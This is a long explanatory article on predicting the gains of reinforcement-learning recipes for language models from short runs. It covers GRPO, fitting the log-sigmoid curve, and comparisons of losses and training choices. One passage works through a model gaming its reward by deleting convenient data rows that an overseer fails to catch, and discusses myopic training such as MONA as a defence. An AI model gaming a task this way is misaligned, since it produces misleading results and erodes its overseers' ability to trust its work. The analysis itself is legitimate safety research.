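# Predicting how far a reinforcement learning recipe for language models will go from small training runs

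## What is being predicted, and why short runs can mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For large language models, this comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) credits reinforcement learning with many of the most important abilities of current models, including long written reasoning and agentic work, where a model acts over many steps.

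Setting up such a run takes dozens of decisions, including the loss function, the number of problems per batch, the maximum length of an answer, the numerical precision of the calculations and which problems to keep. The full set of choices is a *recipe*. Trying every recipe at full scale would cost too much, so laboratories run the candidates briefly, compare the scores and commit the large budget to one of them. The subject here is whether the brief runs justify that commitment. In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues proposed testing this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and using the curve to predict the later part.

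### One step of training

Take a competition maths problem whose answer is 204. The model writes 16 solutions to it. They differ, because the software draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. A small program pulls the final number out of each solution and compares it with 204. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0, and nobody looks at the reasoning. Suppose that 4 of the 16 match. The average reward of the group is 0.25, and the software now gives each solution an *advantage*, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

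$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Each correct solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then changes the model's parameters slightly to make every token in the correct solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. A limit called clipping discourages large changes in any one update. In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, a batch holds 48 problems, so each update uses 768 solutions.

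The scheme is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. But *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, regardless of how much it contributed.

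If all 16 solutions are correct, the average is 1, every reward equals the average, and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 are wrong. In either case the model learns nothing from the 16 solutions, and the compute used to generate them is wasted. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. The model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and the supply of these changes as it improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that the share of fully solved problems rises throughout training, which shrinks the useful part of each batch. Its solution is to keep drawing new problems until every group in the batch contains both correct and wrong solutions. Khatri and colleagues drop the groups that are all correct or all wrong without replacing them, and permanently remove any problem that the model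 has solved at least 90% of the time.

Details of this sort look like housekeeping, but they can matter a lot. In the *DAPO* experiments plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. With the team's changes added one after another, the same starting model reached 50%, and the last change, the redrawing of problems, accounted for the rise from 42% to 50%. (The changes were cumulative, so a different order might have split the credit differently.)

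### The score and the budget

The *pass rate* is the share of sampled answers that the checker marks correct. The forecasts are for the pass rate on a *validation set*, which contains problems from the same source as the training problems but never used for training. Runs repeat the training problems several times, so the pass rate on those could reflect memorization. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 updates, so each point on their curves is an average over 16,000 answers.

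The budget is usually measured in *GPU-hours*, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. This unit is crude because a newer chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an older one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, to separate the algorithm's efficiency from the hardware's. The two measures can rank recipes differently. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which leaves chips partly idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15–35% for pretraining. A recipe that only cuts idle time uses fewer GPU-hours but the same number of operations.

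A forecast covers only one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. It estimates the validation pass rate at several times the compute used so far. Changing the pretrained model changes the curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with a lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### Why pretraining was easier to forecast

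Pretraining has had forecasts of its own since 2020. As Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, recount, Kaplan and colleagues found that year that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, follows a power law in model size, data and compute over several orders of magnitude. Under a power law every doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If one doubling cuts it by 3%, so does the next. On logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, and extending the line gives the forecast. (Neither Kaplan's team nor Hoffmann's influential follow-up of 2022 checked the forecasts at larger scale, according to Zheng and colleagues. DeepSeek did so in 2024.)

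This approach is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, for reasons that Zheng and colleagues set out. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, which shift with every update, whereas a pretraining corpus stays fixed. Loss is also well grounded in information theory, while a reward is whatever the designers chose and may not change smoothly as the model learns. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. If the model's reliability per step rises from 50% to 70%, its pass rate goes from 0.1% to about 3%. A further rise from 70% to 90% takes the pass rate to 35%. Reliability per step improves by the same amount both times, but the pass rate barely moves at first and then jumps. The pass rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line.

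Reinforcement learning also had no standard recipes, whereas pretraining had settled on a few. Khatri and colleagues give this as a reason why practitioners could not say what to scale or how. Earlier scaling studies of reinforcement learning mostly concerned games, and Zheng and colleagues also work with games. Their forecasts hold up well once they replace the average game score with a chess-style Elo rating, but they argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In October 2026, they write that reinforcement learning "has yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling". The S-shaped curve for language models is best read as a proposal with some good evidence behind it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

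### What a wrong guess costs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the run that made the method famous. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how 10,400 updates, with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting, raised a pretrained model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri and colleagues put the run's compute at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. The run would take a little over eight days on a cluster of 512 such chips.

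That was in January 2025, and the share is tiny by current standards. xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* in July 2025. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training took more compute than the base model's entire pretraining. Cursor is describing its own product, so some caution is needed, but the trend toward using more compute for reinforcement learning is hard to doubt.

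Experiments below frontier scale can also take a lot of compute in total. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model on 256 chips for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours, and the team needed six such runs to vary a single setting. Khatri and colleagues used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each of their first comparisons and 100,000 for their largest run, at least 25 times as much.

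### Faster, or higher

Recipes can differ in speed, meaning how much compute they need to reach a given score, and in their *ceiling*, the score they approach as compute grows without limit. The table shows two invented recipes, P and Q, which start from the same model at a pass rate of 20%. P is fast and has a ceiling of 50%, while Q is slow and has a ceiling of 62%.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, recipe P | Pass rate, recipe Q |
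|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 34% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 41% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 48% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

A laboratory that stops both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours and picks the recipe with the higher score will choose P. But the curves cross at 6,500 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 P is ten points behind Q. More compute for P won't close that gap, because P has already reached its ceiling. If Q had the same ceiling as P and were only slower to reach it, extra compute would have closed the gap between them. A recipe's ceiling and its speed therefore need to be measured separately.

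Between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, P gained four points and Q gained seven, so the short runs already gave some sign that Q would overtake P, even though P still had the higher score. Khatri and colleagues try to use the shape of the curves systematically by fitting a formula with separate numbers for speed and ceiling. Crossings also happen in practice. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but reached higher final scores.

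### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

The maths example uses *outcome-based RL*, in which the reward depends on the final result and every earlier step gets credit for it. *Process-based supervision* gives feedback on individual steps, instead of or in addition to the result. *Myopic optimisation* reinforces each step based only on its own immediate reward, not on the rewards of later steps.

A two-step task shows the difference between them. A model receives a table of sales figures, deletes the rows it judges faulty, and then fits a forecast, which a program scores on the remaining rows. One attempt deletes three rows that really are faulty, and its forecast scores 0.7. Another deletes forty rows that are merely hard to forecast, and its forecast scores 0.9 because only easy rows remain. An overseer who reads the deletions rates the first set 0.9 and the second 0.8, because the second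 looks a little suspicious but the overseer misses most of what is wrong with it. The first step then receives the following credit.

| Training method | Honest deletions | Convenient deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Step rewards, with later ones added in | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| Myopic, with the overseer's rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only the last row favours the honest attempt. As the middle row shows, scoring the steps does not by itself remove the incentive to set up a flattering result. The process supervision in *DeepSeekMath* credits each token with the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step and all later ones, so an early step can still gain credit for later rewards it makes possible. Myopic optimisation does not give a step credit for later rewards, and MONA, a training method aimed at this kind of multi-step gaming, builds on it.

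Cutting the link may also hurt performance, because some first steps are good for reasons that show up only later, and an overseer who cannot see those reasons will not reward them. The performance lost in this way, or the extra compute needed to make up for it, is the *capability cost* of the safer method. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method needs an estimate of this cost before the full-scale run, because afterwards the budget is gone and a weaker model may be hard to justify to whoever paid for it. The developer also needs to know whether the method learns more slowly or has a lower performance ceiling, since more GPU-hours can make up for slower learning but not for a lower ceiling.

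Short runs can even mislead developers about whether a safer method raises or lowers performance. Suppose recipe P is the safer method and Q the standard one. P scores three points higher than Q at 4,000 GPU-hours but ten points lower at 100,000. If Q is the safer method instead, a developer who looks only at the 4,000 GPU-hour results would reject it for its lower score, even though it would be both safer and higher-scoring at full scale.

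## Fit the curve to a run

For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours of training with one formula:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the *starting score*, the value of the curve at very low compute, and $A$ is the ceiling. The difference between them is the most that the recipe can gain. The rest of the formula is the fraction of that gain the run has made, which rises from 0 toward 1 as compute grows. When $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, the *midpoint compute*, the denominator is 2 and the run has made half of the gain. $B$, the *efficiency exponent*, sets how steeply the fraction rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, hence the name *log-sigmoid law*.

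Khatri and colleagues presented the paper as an oral at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with an abstract that makes the same claims as the October 2025 version. In their slides, they require only that the curve be a function of compute and that it be bounded, because accuracy is bounded. Many other curves meet both requirements, so the case for this one has to rest on how well it fits.

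### One curve by hand

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL. For its standard run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they report a ceiling of 0.610, an exponent of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. Their table of fitted values leaves out the starting score, so the 0.30 used here is an assumption. At 4,000 GPU-hours the calculation goes:

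$$\left(\frac{2542}{4000}\right)^{1.92} \approx 0.4188, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 0.4188} \approx 0.7048, \qquad R \approx 0.30 + 0.31 \times 0.7048 \approx 0.518$$

The run has made 70% of its gain, and the pass rate is just under 52%. The table shows the same calculation at other budgets, then with one number changed at a time.

| Pass rate at (GPU-hours) | 1,000 | 2,542 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
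| Worked example | 34.4% | 45.5% | 51.8% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Ceiling 0.650 instead of 0.610 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Exponent 1.0 instead of 1.92 | 38.8% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| Midpoint 5,084 instead of 2,542 | 31.3% | 36.5% | 42.0% | 57.9% | 60.9% |
| Starting score 0.20 instead of 0.30 | 25.9% | 40.5% | 48.9% | 59.8% | 61.0% |

Raising the ceiling stretches the whole curve upward, but the effect is hard to see early on. Raising it by four points adds about half a point at 1,000 GPU-hours.

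Of two runs that differ only in the exponent $B$, the one with the larger exponent is behind before the midpoint and ahead after it, so Khatri and colleagues' description of a larger $B$ as more efficient holds only past the midpoint. A smaller exponent spreads the same gain over a wider range of compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is about 10 times for the worked example (from roughly 810 to 7,980 GPU-hours) and 81 times for an exponent of 1.

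Doubling the midpoint doubles the compute needed to reach each score and changes nothing else. The starting score, $R_0$, matters a lot at the beginning but hardly at all by 16,000 GPU-hours, when a ten-point difference at the start has shrunk to 0.3 points. This assumes the other three numbers stay fixed, but in a real fit a different $R_0$ would change them too.

### From checkpoints to a fitted curve

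There is one point per 100 updates, and each averages 16,000 answers to the held-out problems, so the standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points. Every recipe is tested on the same problems throughout, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score and has little effect on comparisons. Khatri and colleagues report that validation scores correlate with scores on outside tests, but they leave a full study of generalization to others.

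They then discard the data from before about 1,500 GPU-hours. For most of their runs, this period covers the first pass through the training problems, about 1,000 updates. The score climbs quickly and almost in a straight line during that pass, and follows the S-curve only afterwards. Less stable recipes can also stall early and recover, which would distort the fit. The cutoff is a rule of thumb. Later cutoffs left too few points, and earlier ones often included noise.

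At roughly 1.5 GPU-hours per update, a run of 4,000 GPU-hours leaves only about 17 evaluations after the cut for fitting three parameters.

Those three are $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, so $R_0$ has to come from somewhere else. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies the same formula to theorem proving, uses the initial solve rate. This is the natural choice, but it assumes that the S-curve extends back to the start of training. In the worked example, the run has already made 27% of its gain by 1,500 GPU-hours, and the S-curve describes training least well in the discarded stretch.

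Fitting the three numbers together is hard, according to Khatri and colleagues. The reason is that they can compensate for each other. Take a second curve with the same starting score, a ceiling of 0.70, an exponent of 1.56 and a midpoint of 3,552 GPU-hours. Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours it stays within 0.7 points of the worked example, which is not much more than the sampling error. At 16,000 GPU-hours the two are more than six points apart. (How long a run must be before the data can tell such curves apart is a separate problem.)

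To deal with this, Khatri and colleagues search a grid of 71 ceilings, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 pairs, a standard routine from the SciPy software library finds the best $B$, and they keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. Because the routine fits only one number at a time, it is unlikely to settle on a poor fit, and different starting guesses gave identical results. The search reliably finds the best combination on the grid, but it doesn't rule out others that fit almost as well.

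The grid spacing is worth checking before repeating this fit. A hundred even steps across that range are about 403 GPU-hours apart, but the published midpoints include 2,818, 2,896 and 2,936, which are much closer together. Some of the fits must have used a finer grid than the one described. Even spacing is also an odd choice for a parameter that acts on a logarithmic axis, since 403 GPU-hours is large relative to 2,500 and tiny relative to 40,000.

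The grid also restricts the fitted ceiling to between 45% and 80%. These limits seem harmless for this set of maths problems, because the highest ceiling among the large runs is 71.0%, for a bigger model called Scout. With an easier or harder validation set, the limits could determine the fitted ceiling. A best fit at the edge of the grid is a sign that the grid should be widened.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes to the other extreme and allows midpoints up to $10^{28}$, with compute measured in hundreds of GPU-hours, which rules out almost nothing beforehand. If the best-fitting midpoint lies far beyond the last data point, the ceiling is almost meaningless, because the run has shown no sign of levelling off. In the same paper, a log-linear law, which is a straight line against the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling, also fits the observed range well.

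### Why not a power law?

On Khatri and colleagues' 100,000 GPU-hour run, the log-sigmoid law predicted the ceiling more reliably than a power law, the form used in pretraining forecasts. The power law was $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. Fitted to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting at 5,000 instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The log-sigmoid law gave 0.645 both times, and the real run levelled off near 0.65. The power law found the right ceiling only when fitted exclusively to high-compute points, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, so it is of little use for forecasting from short runs.

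This power law fails because it flattens from the start when plotted against the logarithm of compute, while the S-curve gets steeper until its midpoint. The large run's midpoint is at about 10,900 GPU-hours, so the points before that curve upward, which this power law can't match. The best fit is therefore nearly a straight line, which can rise a long way before it levels off.

Well past the midpoint, though, the two laws agree. Write $x = (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, $x$ is small and $1/(1+x)$ is close to $1 - x$, so

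$$R(C) \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\left(1 - \frac{C_{\text{mid}}^B}{C^B}\right) = A - \frac{D}{C^B}, \qquad D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$$

In the worked example, this approximation is 3.8 points too low at 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.3 points too low at 8,000, and the error is negligible at 16,000. From there on, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by nearly $2^B$, or about 3.8. But at 1,000 GPU-hours the approximation gives a pass rate of −125%, so using a power law requires choosing a compute threshold and discarding the points below it. Khatri and colleagues give this as another reason for rejecting the power law.

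Near its midpoint, the S-curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In that region, the worked example gains about ten points each time compute doubles. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses this part of the curve because its runs ended too early to determine the ceiling. It reduces the formula of Khatri and colleagues to a log-linear law for the range its runs covered.

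A team whose runs cover only part of the S-curve can therefore report a straight line or a power law without contradicting it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a predictive power law for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It varies model size and data as well as compute, so it does not directly test the single-run formula. Power laws are still viable for reinforcement learning, because Khatri and colleagues have good evidence against only one use of them, extrapolating from the early part of a single run.

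### Other S-curves

Beating a power law doesn't make the log-sigmoid the right S-curve. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a different one from a model of the training dynamics:

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

Here $t$ is training time, $R_\infty$ is the plateau and $\omega$ sets the speed. This curve also rises from a starting score to a plateau, but it does so exponentially, which matters late in the run. If 4% of the gain is still to come, doubling the length of training leaves about 1.1% under the log-sigmoid law with an exponent of 1.92, and only 0.05% under the exponential curve. A laboratory using the exponential curve would therefore stop earlier. *Predictable GRPO* measures how closely its curve follows the runs it was fitted to, which is an easier test than forecasting points outside the fit.

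The log-sigmoid law is also symmetric on a logarithmic axis. The same $B$ controls how sharply the score rises from its starting value and how sharply it levels off at the ceiling. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this symmetry. If a recipe improved quickly at first and then approached its ceiling slowly, the formula could not fit both phases well.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use a more flexible family of curves that can have several bends, each with its own sharpness, but the added flexibility requires more data. Even in a noise-free simulation, they find that a forecast can extrapolate past a bend only if some of the fitted points lie close enough to it. With 17 noisy points, a formula with fewer fitted parameters is probably better.

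*EdgeBench* (2026) gives some support for the log-sigmoid on a related problem. It tracks AI agents as they learn in an environment over 12 hours, so it plots scores against hours of experience, not training compute. Averaged over 134 tasks, the scores of all five models follow log-sigmoid curves very closely, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predict the rest to within one point on a scale of 100. *EdgeBench* attributes the smooth law to the tasks as a group. Averaging over 1,000 maths problems might smooth a reinforcement learning run in a similar way, but this gives no reason to expect the curve to describe progress on a single problem.

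### The error margin

Khatri and colleagues checked their fit to the 100,000 GPU-hour run by changing which points went into it.

| Points used (GPU-hours) | Ceiling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | 1.56 |

The fits that end at 50,000 GPU-hours use almost the same data, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The whole run took 7,400 updates, or about 13.5 GPU-hours per update. If that rate was steady, the first 1,500 GPU-hours contain one evaluation, and the first 5,000 contain three or four of the roughly 37 in the first 50,000. Dropping those two or three extra points moved the power law's ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74, which makes its failure look even worse. The fit to the full run is more informative because it uses twice as much data. It raised the ceiling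 by only 0.01 but lowered the exponent from 1.70 to 1.56, so the ceiling was steadier than the exponent.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* uses a stricter check that is easy to copy. It refits the curve after removing the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, and separately after dropping a random half of the points. The fitted ceiling varies by 1.1%, and the paper treats smaller differences with caution.

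All of these checks refit a single run. As Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains, the method predicts the last stretch of training from earlier measurements on the same learning curve, unlike a pretraining scaling law. Neighbouring points share a history, so an unlucky start would affect all of them, and only repeated runs can be used to measure how much of the result is due to luck.

Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times independently and found that the fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015. They suggest 0.02 as a reasonable margin, so two recipes count as equal if their ceilings are within 0.02 of each other.

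Three runs are very few for setting a margin. If the ceilings spanned the full 0.03, their standard deviation would be roughly 0.018, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.025. A gap of 0.02 between two recipes, each trained once, could easily be chance. The three runs also used a stable recipe, and there is no reason to think that an unstable one would give equally consistent results. Khatri and colleagues don't apply the margin rigidly. When they varied the number of answers per problem, they called the curves essentially unchanged, although the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610.

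They give no error margin for the exponent because its uncertainty depends on the ceiling. Comparing exponents directly is also risky, because $B$ describes how fast a run approaches its own fitted ceiling. With a starting score of 0.30, a pass rate of 0.52 is 71% of the way to a ceiling of 0.61 but 55% of the way to a ceiling of 0.70. The two nearly identical curves from earlier had exponents of 1.92 and 1.56, and almost all of that difference came from the choice of ceiling.

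A rearrangement of the formula makes the dependence explicit. Let $g = (R - R_0)/(A - R_0)$ be the share of the gain made so far. Then

$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = B \ln C - B \ln C_{\text{mid}}$$

which is a straight line in $\ln C$ with slope $B$. Rahman (2026), in *Notes on Reward Scaling Laws*, suggests this transformation for the case where the ceiling is 1, and Khatri and colleagues plot an equivalent version. But $g$ contains $A$. Every change in the ceiling moves all the transformed points and tilts the line.

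To address this, they compare slopes only between recipes whose ceilings agree to within 0.02. They average the ceilings, set $A$ to that average, refit every run and compare the values of $B$. In one such comparison, replacing ScaleRL's loss function with DAPO's left the ceiling roughly unchanged and lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. When the ceilings differ by more than 0.02, a shared ceiling would misrepresent at least one of the runs, so comparing slopes no longer makes sense.

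Even when two runs share a ceiling, their speed depends on the midpoint as well as the exponent. The standard ScaleRL run and the version with answers of up to 32,000 tokens have nearly the same exponent, 1.92 and 1.89, but their midpoints are 2,542 and 11,272 GPU-hours. As a result, the standard run makes 90% of its gain in about 8,000 GPU-hours, while the long-answer run needs about 36,000 to make 90% of its own.

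## Separate changes in the ceiling from changes in speed

Once every run has a fitted ceiling and a fitted speed, a laboratory can tell which choices in a recipe raise the final score and which only help the model reach it sooner. Khatri and colleagues did this in two rounds. Both rounds used a model with 8 billion parameters and drew training and validation problems from the maths set Polaris-53K.

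The first round started from a plain recipe, GRPO with DAPO's clipping rule, and changed one choice at a time. These runs lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 80 chips each. The plain recipe became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, so there was little point in training many of the variants for longer. More stable variants ran longer, to about 6,000 GPU-hours with higher numerical precision and about 7,000 with the best loss function. The second round combined the winning options, reverted them one at a time to their original settings, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The two rounds led to quite different conclusions about what raises the ceiling.

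### Three loss functions

The solutions in a batch usually come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, because training has moved on since the model wrote them. The loss function corrects for this with the *importance ratio* $\rho$, which is the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. Suppose a correct solution contains an unusual word whose probability was 2% and is now 3%. Its ratio is 1.5. For each token, DAPO maximises

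$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon_{\min},\ 1+\epsilon_{\max})\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With $\epsilon_{\max}$ at 0.26, the upper limit is 1.26. Above it the expression is constant, so the unusual word has no effect on the update, even though it belongs to a correct solution. A common word that went from 90% to 99% has a ratio of only 1.1 and still counts. Clipping therefore falls hardest on rare words, and, as Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, these may carry key reasoning steps that the model needs to learn.

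CISPO, a loss from the AI company MiniMax, uses the ratio differently. It maximises

$$\text{sg}\left(\min(\rho,\ \epsilon_{\max})\right)\hat{A}\,\log \pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the token's current probability, and sg ("stop-gradient") makes the software treat the bracket as a fixed weight. The gradient comes from $\log \pi$, so a token above the limit still contributes to the update, but with a capped weight. Unlike before, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the cap on the ratio itself. Khatri and colleagues tried caps of 4, 5 and 8, all high enough to leave the unusual word its full weight of 1.5.

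GSPO, from the team behind the Qwen models, gives the whole solution a single ratio, which Wolfe describes as the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the mean is about 1.0004. This averaging is why GSPO needs much smaller thresholds than DAPO.

In the first round, Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO and CISPO had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

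### A threshold that moves the ceiling

DAPO's low ceiling depends partly on how well the experimenter sets the threshold $\epsilon_{\max}$. As Khatri and colleagues raised it, the fitted ceiling rose to a peak and then fell. According to a published summary of their work, the ceiling was 0.530 with the threshold at 0.26 and 0.480 with it at 0.27. GRPO typically uses 0.2, and the DAPO team used 0.28, which is past the peak on these figures. A laboratory that copied the DAPO team's value would probably find a ceiling below 0.5 on this model, and could easily blame the loss function when lowering the threshold by 0.02 would have raised the ceiling by about 0.05.

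A five-point drop from a change of 0.01 is suspiciously large. Three runs of a much more stable recipe produced ceilings up to 0.03 apart, so some of this gap may be luck. But the general pattern is plausible. The DAPO team found that a low upper limit keeps rare tokens from becoming more likely, which makes the model's answers too uniform, and that a very high limit leaves clipping with little effect.

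CISPO was much less sensitive, and the choice among its three caps made no significant difference. GSPO was also easy to tune once Khatri and colleagues had found the right order of magnitude, which took some work. The published scale, around 0.0001, did poorly in their set-up, and they settled on values of 0.004 to 0.005. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), however, 0.0001 gave the best benchmark results. Its version of GSPO adds a second network, as PPO does, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. *Step 3.5 Flash* also chose its threshold after only 200 updates, which may be too soon if a threshold can move the ceiling.

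Khatri and colleagues preferred CISPO to GSPO mainly because it was more stable. Several of their GSPO runs collapsed partway through, and they looked for a bug but found none. Restarting from a saved copy worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *Step 3.5 Flash* also failed to get consistent convergence from GSPO on mixtures of experts, although it was comparing GSPO with its own method. Yet Wolfe reports that the GSPO team found the loss especially good at keeping large mixtures of experts stable, and used it to train Qwen3. These conflicting results make it hard to assign GSPO a fixed level of stability, let alone a fixed ceiling.

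### Rounding errors and waiting chips

Of the 80 chips in each run, 64 generated solutions and 16 updated the model. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities even with the same parameters. This moves the importance ratio away from 1 when it should equal 1. According to Khatri and colleagues, MiniMax found that the mismatch was worst at the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. To address this, MiniMax computed that layer at 32-bit precision (FP32) in both the generation and training software. When Khatri and colleagues added this change to the plain recipe, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

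Wolfe reads this result as a gain in speed too, but Khatri and colleagues cite the precision fix as an exception to their usual finding that the better option improved both ceiling and efficiency. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the exponents can't be compared when the ceilings are nine points apart.

*PipelineRL* changes when the chips do their work. In the older scheme, PPO-off-policy-8, the generators produce 6,144 solutions to 384 problems, and the trainers then use them for eight updates. By the eighth update, the model that produced the solutions is seven updates old. Chips also sit idle, which Interconnects compares to giving a model eight questions at once and waiting for the slowest answer before asking more.

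In PipelineRL, the generators run continuously. They receive new parameters after each update, even in the middle of a solution, and start new problems as soon as they have room. The trainers pause only if they get eight updates ahead. Interconnects credits these two generation techniques with more than a fourfold increase in throughput over standard set-ups. In the runs of Khatri and colleagues, PipelineRL had a much higher efficiency exponent than the older scheme and about the same ceiling. A limit of four updates worked as well as eight. PipelineRL's advantage would look smaller if compute were measured in operations instead of GPU-hours.

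### Averages, and which problems to keep

The remaining choices determine how much each token, solution and problem counts. GRPO averages within each solution first, so if one solution to a problem has 2,000 tokens and another has 10,000, a token in the long one counts a fifth as much as a token in the short one. *Prompt averaging* gives every problem the same total weight and counts all tokens written for that problem equally. *Token averaging* counts every token in the batch equally, which gives more weight to problems with long solutions. Prompt averaging had the highest ceiling in the first round.

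*Advantage normalisation* is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's formula. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and one group of 16 solutions has one correct solution while a second group of 16 has eight. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, which gives the lone correct solution an advantage of 3.87 and each correct solution in the second group an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lone correct solution counts less than twice as much as each correct solution in the second group, rather than almost four times as much. A third option divides every group by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the smaller ratio. All three performed about equally well, and Khatri and colleagues chose the batch version because it was marginally better and, in their view, theoretically sound.

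Dropping the groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong raised the ceiling. These groups teach the model nothing but still count in the average, so if 16 of the 48 problems in a batch are like this, including them shrinks the update by a third. *No-Positive-Resampling*, which removes easy problems from training on the assumption that they usually stay easy, also raised the ceiling.

ScaleRL combines the best-performing options, all of them existing methods. It uses PipelineRL, the CISPO loss, 32-bit precision at the output layer, prompt averaging and batch-level normalisation. It also drops uninformative groups and removes easy problems from later training. To control length, it interrupts the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning with a message that time is up. The alternative is to reduce the reward for long correct solutions, with a penalty that starts at 12,000 tokens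 and reaches a full point at 14,000.

### Taking one component out

The first-round gains don't add up, although they should if each were a fixed property of its component. The ceiling is 0.61 for the plain recipe with only the precision fix and 0.610 for the complete ScaleRL recipe with all its other improvements.

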